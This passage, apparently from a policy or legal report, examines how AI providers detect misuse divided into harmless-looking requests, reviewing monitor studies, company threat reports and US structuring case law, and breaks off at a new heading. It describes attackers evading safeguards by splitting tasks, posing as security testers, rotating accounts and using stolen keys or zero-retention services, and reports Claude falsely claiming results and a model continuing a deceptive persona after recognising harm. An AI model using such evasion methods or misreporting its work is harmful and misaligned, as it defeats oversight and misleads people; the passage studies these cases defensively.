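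The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 questions. They kept the 4,042 on which several capable models agreed about the answer, and narrowed those to the 1,227 that Anthropic's models refused. From these, they selected 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also kept some cybersecurity questions.

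For the detection test, the researchers used smaller questions derived from this refused set and from the original test. The guarded models nearly always answered these smaller questions. The researchers gave the single-message detector one small question and tested whether it could identify which set the question came from. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

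Llama Guard, a free safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 at first and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on a fifth of the examples. This training favoured the defender, since a real provider would not have samples of the exact misuse it was about to face.

The history-based detector classified users instead of individual questions. For each simulated user, who had sent between 10 and 400 requests, it stored up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and evaluated them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised the score of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. History helped much more when the model was capable enough to find the pattern in it. All the detectors still raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity.

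The simulated users' questions were drawn at random from a pool, so the users had no projects or changes of interest that might explain their requests. The researchers also labelled a small question harmful if it came from a harmful larger question, though some of the small questions may have been harmless by themselves. That makes the scores for single messages hard to interpret, but it also supports judging all of a user's requests together.

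### Connecting sessions and accounts

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, drawn partly from real ChatGPT conversations. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent of the harmful cases (its recall), and 96.2 per cent of its alarms were correct (its precision). A detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions raised recall to 72.0 per cent, with 94.5 per cent precision.

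Their own design, Magnet, reached 75.0 per cent recall with similar precision. It uses expert-written checklists of the components of particular crimes. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, the components might be a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a model marks which components the AI has produced for the user, and Magnet raises an alarm once an account has enough of them.

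Of the methods in these studies, this is the closest to adding up cash transactions, and a reviewer can see why an alarm went off. But an honest web developer might also collect a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. The checklists cover only crimes that their writers thought to include. Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector was small, about five cases if half the scenarios were harmful.

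Liao and colleagues' system searches stored past requests for those that seem to serve the same aim as the new one, then has a classifier judge them together. With Llama-3.1-8B as the classifier, increasing the number of retrieved requests from one to five raised recall from 49.5 to 76.5 per cent and lowered precision only from 92.9 to 91.2 per cent.

They then mixed the test requests with 50,000 real ones from ChatGPT users. The top search result belonged to the same project 95.7 per cent of the time, but only 77.2 per cent of the time after they added similar requests from other projects. In the hardest version, the figure for harmful requests was between 51 and 62 per cent, depending on the search model. Similar requests from other projects reduced accuracy more than the number of stored requests did. Liao and colleagues warn that the system might combine an innocent person's unrelated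 questions into an apparent plan.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the 2025 benchmark, describe a monitor they built to work across accounts. It scores each request, groups similar conversations from all users and sends a group to a more thorough automated review only when that group has accumulated enough suspicion. About 99 per cent of traffic therefore passes with almost no extra delay.

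In simulated traffic with ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the history-based monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of the hacking campaigns while wrongly refusing 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of innocent conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar rate of wrongful refusals. With 100 innocent conversations for every harmful one, the history-based monitor caught 66 per cent and the ordinary one 55 per cent, when both wrongly refused about 1.5 per cent of innocent conversations. At that rate, 27,200 innocent conversations produce about 400 wrongful refusals, compared with 272 harmful conversations in total.

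An early version of the monitor also kept ambiguous conversations in memory for too long, which caused many false alarms. To reduce them, the researchers changed how the monitor stored and ranked evidence.

### Innocent users and early alarms

Most of these experiments used whatever innocent traffic was available, but in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) deliberately included innocent cases that looked suspicious. The study compared three detectors on two sets of 26 attacks, using the same innocent cases for both. Individual sessions in the second set contained less evidence of an attack.

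| What the detector read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, plainly innocent | False alarms, suspicious-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading selected messages worked better than reading the full history, even though the full history always fitted easily within the model's capacity. The selection probably helped by leaving out much of the routine activity around an attack. With only 14 innocent cases in each group, the exact rates mean little, and Azarafrooz rules out using them to make claims about real traffic. Still, even the best detector flagged three innocent cases that looked suspicious.

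In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also measured when monitors raised the alarm. They used 1,165 transcripts, half of them harmful, of an AI agent carrying out tasks split into a series of requests. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10 per cent of innocent transcripts, a monitor that read one message at a time caught 78 per cent of the harmful ones, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96 per cent.

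However, the monitor that read the whole conversation raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only 17 per cent of harmful transcripts. For the best design, the figure was 50 per cent. Most of the other alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that was harmless in itself. An early alarm may prove right, but the provider has less evidence at that point and the user may still stop.

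The agent may also be about to refuse. For most of the models tested, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step. One AI model wrote all the transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues caution against treating the headline scores as proof that the monitors are ready for real traffic.

### Why most alarms would be false

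Harmful cases made up half of some of these test sets, but they are probably a tiny fraction of real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, explains that ignoring this difference is a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. When misconduct is rare, even a detector that scores well can produce many false alarms, because so many of the people it monitors are innocent.

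Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that a second review keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
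| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second review | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

More than 99 per cent of the monitor's alarms are false. The second review greatly increases the proportion of flagged accounts that are malicious, but more than half are still innocent, and 19 of the 100 malicious accounts have been missed. If each review took 15 minutes, checking all the alarms would take about 2,500 hours. The second review also has to use new information, such as the original requests, because a reviewer who reads only the summary that set off the alarm may well repeat the monitor's mistake.

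The assumed monitor is better than most of those in the experiments. Assuming half of Isak and Dressman's scenarios were harmful, Magnet wrongly flagged 3 to 4 per cent of the innocent ones. At that rate, Magnet would raise well over 300,000 false alarms among 10 million accounts.

The same monitor's alarms would be much more reliable in a group of 10,000 accounts that the provider already suspected, perhaps because it had linked the group to stolen payment cards. If 100 of those accounts were malicious, the monitor would raise 90 true alarms and about 10 false ones. An alarm's value as evidence therefore depends on both the monitor and which accounts the provider is screening.

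*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two-stage screening refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate would be lower. The system assesses each exchange in the context of its conversation, not the whole account. If each request had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of refusal, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal. A rule that treated one refusal as grounds for suspecting the account would therefore cast suspicion on many heavy users.

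*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a similar problem at MagicSchool, an education company that uses AI models to check the quality of its product. Once real failures had become rare, a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the alarms.

The experiments are good evidence that a provider with access to related requests can often connect them, sometimes quickly enough to intervene. They cannot establish how well any company's monitor works in practice. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that there were no public evaluations of the main AI companies' in-house monitors. Laboratory results also cannot determine what a reasonable provider must do, because that depends on the cost of monitoring, the loss of privacy and the severity of the harm.

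### What an alarm proves

In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance that an account is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 112. That is a good reason to look more closely, but the chance is still far too low to count as knowledge, and too low for wilful blindness.

The second review raises the chance to 45 per cent, still slightly below the civil standard of more likely than not. But this is an average, and what the provider knows about a particular account depends on what the review found. A reviewer might find one account whose requests fit together in only one plausible way, and another that obviously belongs to a student. The provider could then know about the first user's plan and have no reason to suspect the second user, although the monitor gave both accounts the same score.

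Under FinCEN's rule, a bank is held to know any total its systems have added up. This works for cash because $7,000 and $5,000 always make $12,000, but a monitor's conclusion that several requests form a plan is an estimate. If the law treated every such estimate as knowledge, the provider in the example would be held to know of about 10,000 plans that did not exist.

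## AI companies' reports of misuse divided into small tasks

Unlike those experiments, AI companies' threat reports describe real users, whose purposes the company has to infer from the records it has. Anthropic has published the most detail on splitting.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had "high confidence" in this attribution, according to Smith's *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (2025), but Anthropic's report does not give the evidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers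 and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The attackers built software around Claude that divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They probably needed this claim as well as the splitting, because some of the tasks, such as sorting a company's private data by its intelligence value, look suspicious unless the company has agreed to a test. Security firms do break into their clients' systems with permission, and Claude could not tell from a single task whether a company had given it.

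Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also made false claims, such as having obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

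At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic reports that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Activity over time therefore revealed the plan, but investigators had to look at several accounts to see its full extent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the first alarm came from one account or from several. Claude had also kept running notes on the attackers' progress so that they could resume after a break, and reading those notes would have revealed much more than reading any single task.

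Security researchers soon questioned the report, mainly its claims about autonomy. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* describes experts who thought Anthropic had exaggerated its claims and played down the human role, and some who suspected a marketing motive. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers similar objections.

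They have a point about the percentage. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and did not define a unit of work. In the example above, Claude did nearly all the work if work is measured in hours, but a person decided to attack. The report also names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as server addresses, that outsiders could check. These doubts matter less to the question of splitting, since attackers who did more of the work themselves could still have divided it this way. But the account of how they divided it relies on the same unpublished records.

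### Plans that an account's history revealed

Anthropic described many more cases in September 2026, and one allows a rough comparison between open and divided requests. An Iranian user was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. The user worked through free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations, so perhaps no single account held the whole project.

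A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons, splitting the work across sessions so that no single one showed its full intent. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but not all. Much of the software already existed by the time the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Within hours, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work, but did not explain what first prompted suspicion.

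Linking accounts can also show that most of them are harmless. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were developing a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work.

The procurement case is the closest to splitting cash deposits. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look up suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents. Anthropic called these requests "individually mundane". Some of the goods had both civilian and military uses, and the emails to suppliers concealed who would receive the goods. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a superior that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

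One account held both the routine requests and the briefings. The best evidence of purpose was what the person said, as with Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases, and the pattern of transactions alone would have been much weaker evidence. A monitor that read only the price requests would have had little reason to raise an alarm. Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customers for some orders belonged to the Russian government or defence industry.

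### A fraud spread over thousands of conversations

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people for jobs Claude couldn't do, such as video calls.

In this case the pieces were separate conversations with separate victims, and none of them was a step towards a later crime. Each looked like an ordinary conversation on a role-play or companion app. Anthropic reports that the deception and the way the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange".

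That is slightly overstated, because the studio's standing instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, and in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm before the model carried on in character. Still, a companion app might give similar instructions even when its customers know they are talking to software. To recognise the fraud, an investigator had to know what the studio told its customers, which meant comparing the conversations with the studio's development work or the apps themselves.

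Other companies' models had smaller roles. One suggested replies for the hired workers to send, and another produced profile pictures. A provider that saw only the pictures would have had even less reason to be suspicious than Anthropic did. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers.

### Resellers, stolen keys and unstored prompts

A reseller buys access to a model and passes it on to its own customers, some of whom may live in countries the provider doesn't serve. Anthropic investigated one account that had sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days and found it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used it for about an hour to write a grant application for virus research. A monitor that assessed this account as a whole would have combined the work of unrelated people, the error Liao and colleagues warned about.

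By contrast, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce invented political news. The content was easy to recognise because the user called it "fake news" and ordered it in identical batches of 15 headlines and three stories. Using many accounts helped the user avoid usage limits and detection, but the fixed format let investigators recognise the operation on any account.

Other users work through stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself. For a month, a French-speaking hacker ran a campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The hacker's traffic was mixed with the key owners' own, so an account-level alarm would have identified a victim of the theft instead of the hacker.

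Zero data retention removes the history of requests. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus, which started an investigation. Investigators found that the request would normally have come through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its users' requests. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts, and mentioned their academic customers in those requests. This helped to show what the platform did.

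The operator regained access within days of the bans, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. The platform also sent some requests to other companies' models when Claude was likely to refuse them, so Anthropic could not have seen all of the work even if it had stored every prompt it received.

### Judging purpose from the institution

Anthropic took that grant application seriously because of its content and because the research would take place at a military institute. The same research could help develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

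The September report describes five biology cases. It withholds the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries because, Anthropic explains, they are working scientists and "we do not assert that they intended harm". In one case, a researcher co-wrote progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague. Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and this was expert research on new compounds.

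Each of these signs of purpose is weak on its own. A military institute may study a virus to protect soldiers. Scientists in a country without access to Claude have to hide their location to use it at all, so a false location is poor evidence that they are also hiding a weapon. A vague report is consistent with secrecy about a weapon, but also with ordinary secrecy about unpublished research.

Anthropic didn't have to settle the question before acting. In at least the last two cases, it banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is against its rules whatever the research was for. A provider can apply such a rule easily, as a pharmacist can apply the limits on cold medicine, but a ban on this basis doesn't establish that anybody was assembling a weapon.

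Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harmful use. Anthropic does not give the exact split, but this is one of the few figures in the report that indicate how much innocent work surrounds the worrying cases.

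### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected these from all the accounts banned in that period because the records were detailed enough to compare with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The comparison produced 13,873 observations.

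They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Because they chose the accounts for their level of detail, neither percentage describes all hackers who use Claude, or even all those Anthropic banned.

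Counting the techniques each account used was a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The median account used 16. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

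Guru and colleagues conclude that the espionage group stood out because of how it connected the steps. That supports judging a plan as a whole instead of counting its suspicious parts, but the argument relies heavily on one case, and Anthropic both designed the scale and scored the accounts. The study also treats each account as one actor, which doesn't fit the reseller with a dozen customers or the person with 29 accounts.

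### What OpenAI and Google saw

A single account has sometimes revealed a plan to OpenAI even though the user carried out most of it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

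Several ChatGPT accounts and one API customer were used for different parts of a romance scam run from Cambodia against Indonesian men. The API customer's chatbot greeted the targets, and human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate later messages. OpenAI had to combine the accounts to see the whole workflow, but some conversations were revealing on their own. For example, a few users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's main evidence for the scale of the fraud was figures the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

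Other investigations depended on information from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts that led to a supposed expert institute whose website contained copied academic work. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after a tip from OpenAI, and began its inquiry into a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary organisation.

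Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one hacking group sent thousands of repetitive prompts while researching software flaws. That volume is easy to notice on one account. It is harder to notice with tools, also described in the report, that register accounts automatically and switch between them.

Google also discovered attack code that criminals planned to use on a large scale. It concluded from the style that an AI model had helped to write the code, though probably not Google's own model, Gemini. Google warned the maker of the vulnerable software, which may have prevented the attack. Google had the finished code but apparently none of the requests used to produce it. Any records of those requests would be with another provider, or with the criminals if they ran a model on their own computers.

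### What outsiders cannot check

These reports are first-hand, and nobody else could have written most of them, because only the provider and the user see the prompts. They are most convincing where a company admits a failure. Anthropic had little to gain by disclosing that its safeguards worked less well against divided requests, or that a banned operator returned within days. It had more to gain from concluding that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires data retention and checks on users' institutions, a policy that many customers dislike. The cases support that conclusion, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

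It also warns that its cases are not typical, because it selected the most notable and novel ones. In several cases, the users revealed the misuse through a candid briefing, a status report or an extraordinary number of requests. People who divided their work just as carefully but wrote nothing revealing and kept to a normal pace would be much less likely to appear in a threat report. The published cases therefore probably make account histories look more revealing than they usually are. None of the reports provides a way to estimate how much misuse went undetected.

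Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. Microsoft published findings on a method that Russian hackers used in one of Anthropic's cases, and the FBI issued an alert about a fraud that OpenAI described. Anthropic's September report also lists web domains and other traces that specialists can look up. This evidence helps confirm that the operations existed, but confirming how the users divided their requests would require the prompts.

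No court has tested the companies' accounts of splitting, and the banned users' side is almost entirely missing. This could matter, because the IRS's structuring seizures also looked reasonable from the pattern of transactions until auditors read the files and found that most involved lawful money. AI companies may well be more accurate, particularly in the cases they choose to publish. But they have not published how many users they banned for an apparent plan and later found to be innocent, and no independent auditor has published a similar review of their files.

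## Proving that separate requests belong to one plan

AI companies can ban an account on suspicion, but a court needs proof. Take the seller of fake concert tickets again, with questions about ticket security, home printing, listing photos and resale sites. To hold someone responsible for the whole scheme on the basis of those requests, a prosecutor or claimant may have to prove four things:

- Identity: one person, or people working together, sent all the requests.
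- Connection: the requests belong to one project. Somebody could ask about printing for work and about resale sites because they can't go to a concert.
- Intent: the person meant to sell fakes. A props maker for a school play might ask the first two questions.
- Contribution: the answers helped to bring about the harm.

Not every case needs all four. A ticket fraudster is guilty no matter who taught him to print the tickets, so contribution matters mainly in claims against the provider.

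### What a pattern of deposits can prove

Between 26 September 2000 and 16 January 2001, William MacPherson, a New York City police officer, made 32 cash deposits totaling $258,100 at three banks. None was above $10,000. On six days in October and November, he deposited $9,000 at each bank, a total of $27,000 a day, and no bank had to file a currency transaction report (CTR).

Prosecutors suggested that he had been hiding the money from a man who was suing him for $2.5 million over an injury, and that he felt safe banking it once the case settled for $27,000. They did not claim that the money came from crime, and they had no direct evidence that he knew about the reporting rule or wanted to evade it. The jury convicted him anyway, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

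In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit reinstated the conviction. MacPherson already had the cash and could have deposited it in one visit, but he used 32 transactions. The judges thought a jury could reasonably conclude that he accepted the inconvenience because he knew about the $10,000 reporting threshold and wanted to stay under it. They held that a pattern of transactions can be enough alone to prove knowledge and intent. There was also other evidence in this case. His bank had filed four CTRs on his large withdrawals in 1998 and 1999, and the manager who handled the first one usually completed the form with the customer sitting across the desk.

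The ruling is about what a jury may infer. An appeals court asks only whether any rational jury could have convicted. The jury chooses between guilty and innocent explanations, so another jury could have acquitted MacPherson on the same evidence.

In *United States v. Taylor* (2016), the same court found a pattern too weak for any rational jury to infer an intent to evade reports. Dewey Taylor, who owned a liquor store in Buffalo, split sums of more than $10,000 into two or three deposits on seven occasions over 20 months. But he gave the parts to the same teller, usually within minutes, and his credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and report them. During the same period he made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000, including two of $10,100.

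The appeals court upheld Taylor's conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine, but that conviction wasn't enough to sustain the structuring charges. On appeal, the government suggested that he had deposited the shop's money in large sums and split only the drug money. That would have explained the mix of large and small deposits, but prosecutors had never presented the theory to the jury.

The pattern was more suspicious in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Thomas* (2018). Ashley Thomas made 34 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each, totalling over $200,000, at 28 bank branches in California. Other people had deposited the money, and she withdrew similar amounts a day or two later. The majority reversed her structuring convictions because nothing showed that she had set the pattern or knew the reason for it. A dissenting judge would have upheld them, partly because Thomas had given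 a teller and an IRS agent false and inconsistent explanations. Her lies are suspicious, but someone can lie because money comes from drugs without knowing about a reporting threshold.

Thomas is in a similar position to someone who gives an AI agent a task. The agent decides how to divide the work, so hundreds of small requests are poor evidence that its user wanted to avoid screening. Telling the agent to divide the work so that the provider wouldn't notice would be much better evidence.

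### The facts that count

Judges in structuring cases look at several kinds of evidence, most of which have a counterpart in AI records.

| Kind of evidence | In the cash cases | Possible counterpart in AI records |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | MacPherson visited three banks in one day | One account asks for the next step soon after another receives an answer |
| Repetition | 23 of his 32 deposits were between $9,000 and $9,200 | A user divides the same task in the same way for several targets |
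| No other reason | He had the cash already and could have deposited it together | A user opens a new account for each step, though one conversation would work better |
| Concealment | Thomas used new accounts and many branches | A user gives false names or a false occupation |
| Reaction to a warning | A customer named Gibbons asked for six checks instead of one after his bank mentioned the report | A user divides a request after the model refuses it |
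| Statements | Thomas gave inconsistent explanations | A user states the aim, in a prompt or elsewhere |
| Evidence of innocence | Taylor made 17 large deposits openly | A user asks openly for the same material |

Splitting a cash transaction is inconvenient, so people who do it probably have a reason. That inference is weaker for AI requests, because people normally use AI models in small steps. A programmer may ask for one function at a time because it is easier to check, and a student may ask a string of questions because each answer raises another. Spreading the steps over several accounts is stronger evidence of deliberate splitting, because the earlier work isn't available to the model and the user has to explain it again. Even that can be innocent, since some people keep separate accounts for home and work.

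AI requests also lack the kind of evidence that a $9,900 deposit provides by falling just below a published threshold. Providers publish no comparably precise threshold for screening requests, so no one can show that a user stayed just below one.

### Chatbot logs in recent prosecutions

Legal experts quoted by ABC 17 News compare chatbot conversations with internet search histories, which prosecutors already use as evidence of motive and state of mind. The best-known example is the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht for arson in Los Angeles. Prosecutors had no eyewitness, but alleged that he lit a brush fire around midnight on New Year's Eve 2024, and that it smouldered underground for about a week before strong winds turned it into the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people.

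At the LA fire suspect's first trial, in June 2026, jurors heard that months before the fire he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city in flames. He cursed at it when it responded that the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). An agent also testified that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, he had asked ChatGPT how to delete video messages from iCloud, according to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026).

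Ten of the 12 jurors still favoured acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). One of them told reporters that the case had "a lot of holes", according to KEYT. A lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal thought the hardest part was connecting the first fire to the disaster days later. Prosecutors then obtained a new indictment whose first charge covered only the New Year's Eve fire, so they no longer had to prove the connection on that charge, according to *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026).

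A second jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht on 20 November, according to LAist's *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026). But jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026), an article on a conservative legal blog. Neither trial is good evidence that chat logs alone persuade juries.

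In a Florida case, a financial analyst used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He accepted a plea agreement on charges that included threats and cyberstalking. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports that he received eight years' probation and that he had been calling the woman from different numbers. His conduct outside the chat made it harder to dismiss the messages as fantasy.

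Defendants may also create evidence while preparing a defence. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover fraud defendant Bradley Heppner's exchanges with a widely used chatbot, according to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026). The separate protection for legal work product did not keep them from the government either, as Perkins Coie's *Federal Court Rules Client’s Use of Generative AI Is Not Privileged* explains.

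In Los Angeles and Florida, prosecutors used the logs to show motive, intent or behaviour after the event. They did not have to prove that harmless-looking requests formed a plan or that the model's answers caused any harm, so the cases do not settle the hardest questions about splitting.

### Better and worse evidence than bank slips

A bank slip records an amount, a place and a time, but a chat log can also record why the person wanted something. Prosecutors in structuring cases usually have to infer that purpose.

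A log can also show how a user reacted to a refusal. FinCEN describes a customer who handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 to deposit in two accounts, then removed $100 from each when the teller began to prepare a currency transaction report (CTR). A user who is refused and immediately asks for the same thing in four parts has done something similar.

But a warning's value as evidence depends on what the person learned from it. In *United States v. Baydoun* (1993), which *MacPherson* discusses, a customer with $16,700 reduced his deposit to $3,000 after a teller mentioned a "form", then deposited the rest over two days. The Sixth Circuit found no evidence of intent to evade government reporting, because the teller had not said what the form was. A model that replies only that it can't help gives its user just as little information. The user may think the model misunderstood, and rewording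 is a natural response because models do refuse harmless requests. Splitting a request after a refusal that explains the danger would be stronger evidence of intent to evade.

Logs are also worse evidence than bank slips because a prompt may be fiction or idle curiosity, while a deposit moves real money. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that Massachusetts prosecutors allege a teenager charged with murdering his family had used ChatGPT to create dark fantasies. Many people write murder stories without wanting to kill anyone, so prosecutors need evidence that connects such a story to a real plan, such as a victim's actual address.

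The defendant may also write prompts expecting investigators to read them. Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person could be at fault for a fire lit by a cigarette. According to Fortune (2025), the criminal complaint treated this as an attempt to manufacture an innocent explanation. It may have been, but if investigators assume that only the incriminating questions are sincere, the log can only hurt the defendant.

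Long logs also allow selective quotation. According to AI Directory, the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT in the preceding year, and prosecutors said that over 200 of them could be used at trial. The other messages could make those 200 seem more or less incriminating, so the defence needs access to all of them.

### Missing and divided records

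US banks generally have to keep records required by the Bank Secrecy Act for five years. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default. If MacPherson's banks had kept records for only 30 days, an investigator looking on the day of his last deposit would have found 11 deposits totalling $76,100. The best evidence of intent, the records of all six days on which he took $9,000 to each bank, would have been gone.

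Investigators can ask a provider to preserve records while they apply for access, but the provider may have already deleted them or, under zero data retention, never stored the content. If a user deletes chats after learning of an investigation, prosecutors can use the deletion as evidence, as with the iCloud question, but automatic deletion under a company's normal policy isn't evidence of anything. Missing records can also hurt innocent people. A user who spent a month repairing software can't use the log to show this if it covers only the last week.

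The user's phone or computer may have copies of conversations with several providers. Searching it is often the simplest way to gather the separate requests, but investigators first need a suspect.

Investigators can link accounts by comparing payment cards, phone numbers, network addresses, devices and working hours, but each of these can mislead. Students on one campus may share a network address, a family may share a card, and a reseller may put a dozen strangers behind one account. Investigators can also link accounts by the content of the requests, but that risks circular reasoning. If they attribute two accounts to one person only because the requests would fit together as a plan, they can't then use the common author as independent evidence of a plan. A shared payment card or a file that passes from one account to the other would link the accounts without assuming a plan.

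Prosecutors also have to authenticate the records. Under the federal rules, they need only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what they claim it is. A provider can usually certify that a log came from its systems, but this doesn't prove who was typing. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), the Second Circuit ordered a new trial because prosecutors had used a social media page with the defendant's name and photograph without showing that he had created it. For a shared AI account, prosecutors would look for personal details in the conversation or evidence that the defendant was using the device at the time.

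Investigators also need a reliable record of the model's answers. Just Security notes that a model may respond differently to the same input, so asking again can't reliably recover a deleted answer. Even a complete log proves only that the model sent the answer. To prove that the answer contributed to an attack, a claimant would need further evidence, such as generated code that reappears in the software used for the attack. A defendant might still argue that the attacker could have found equivalent code in a textbook.

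### When US investigators can read the logs

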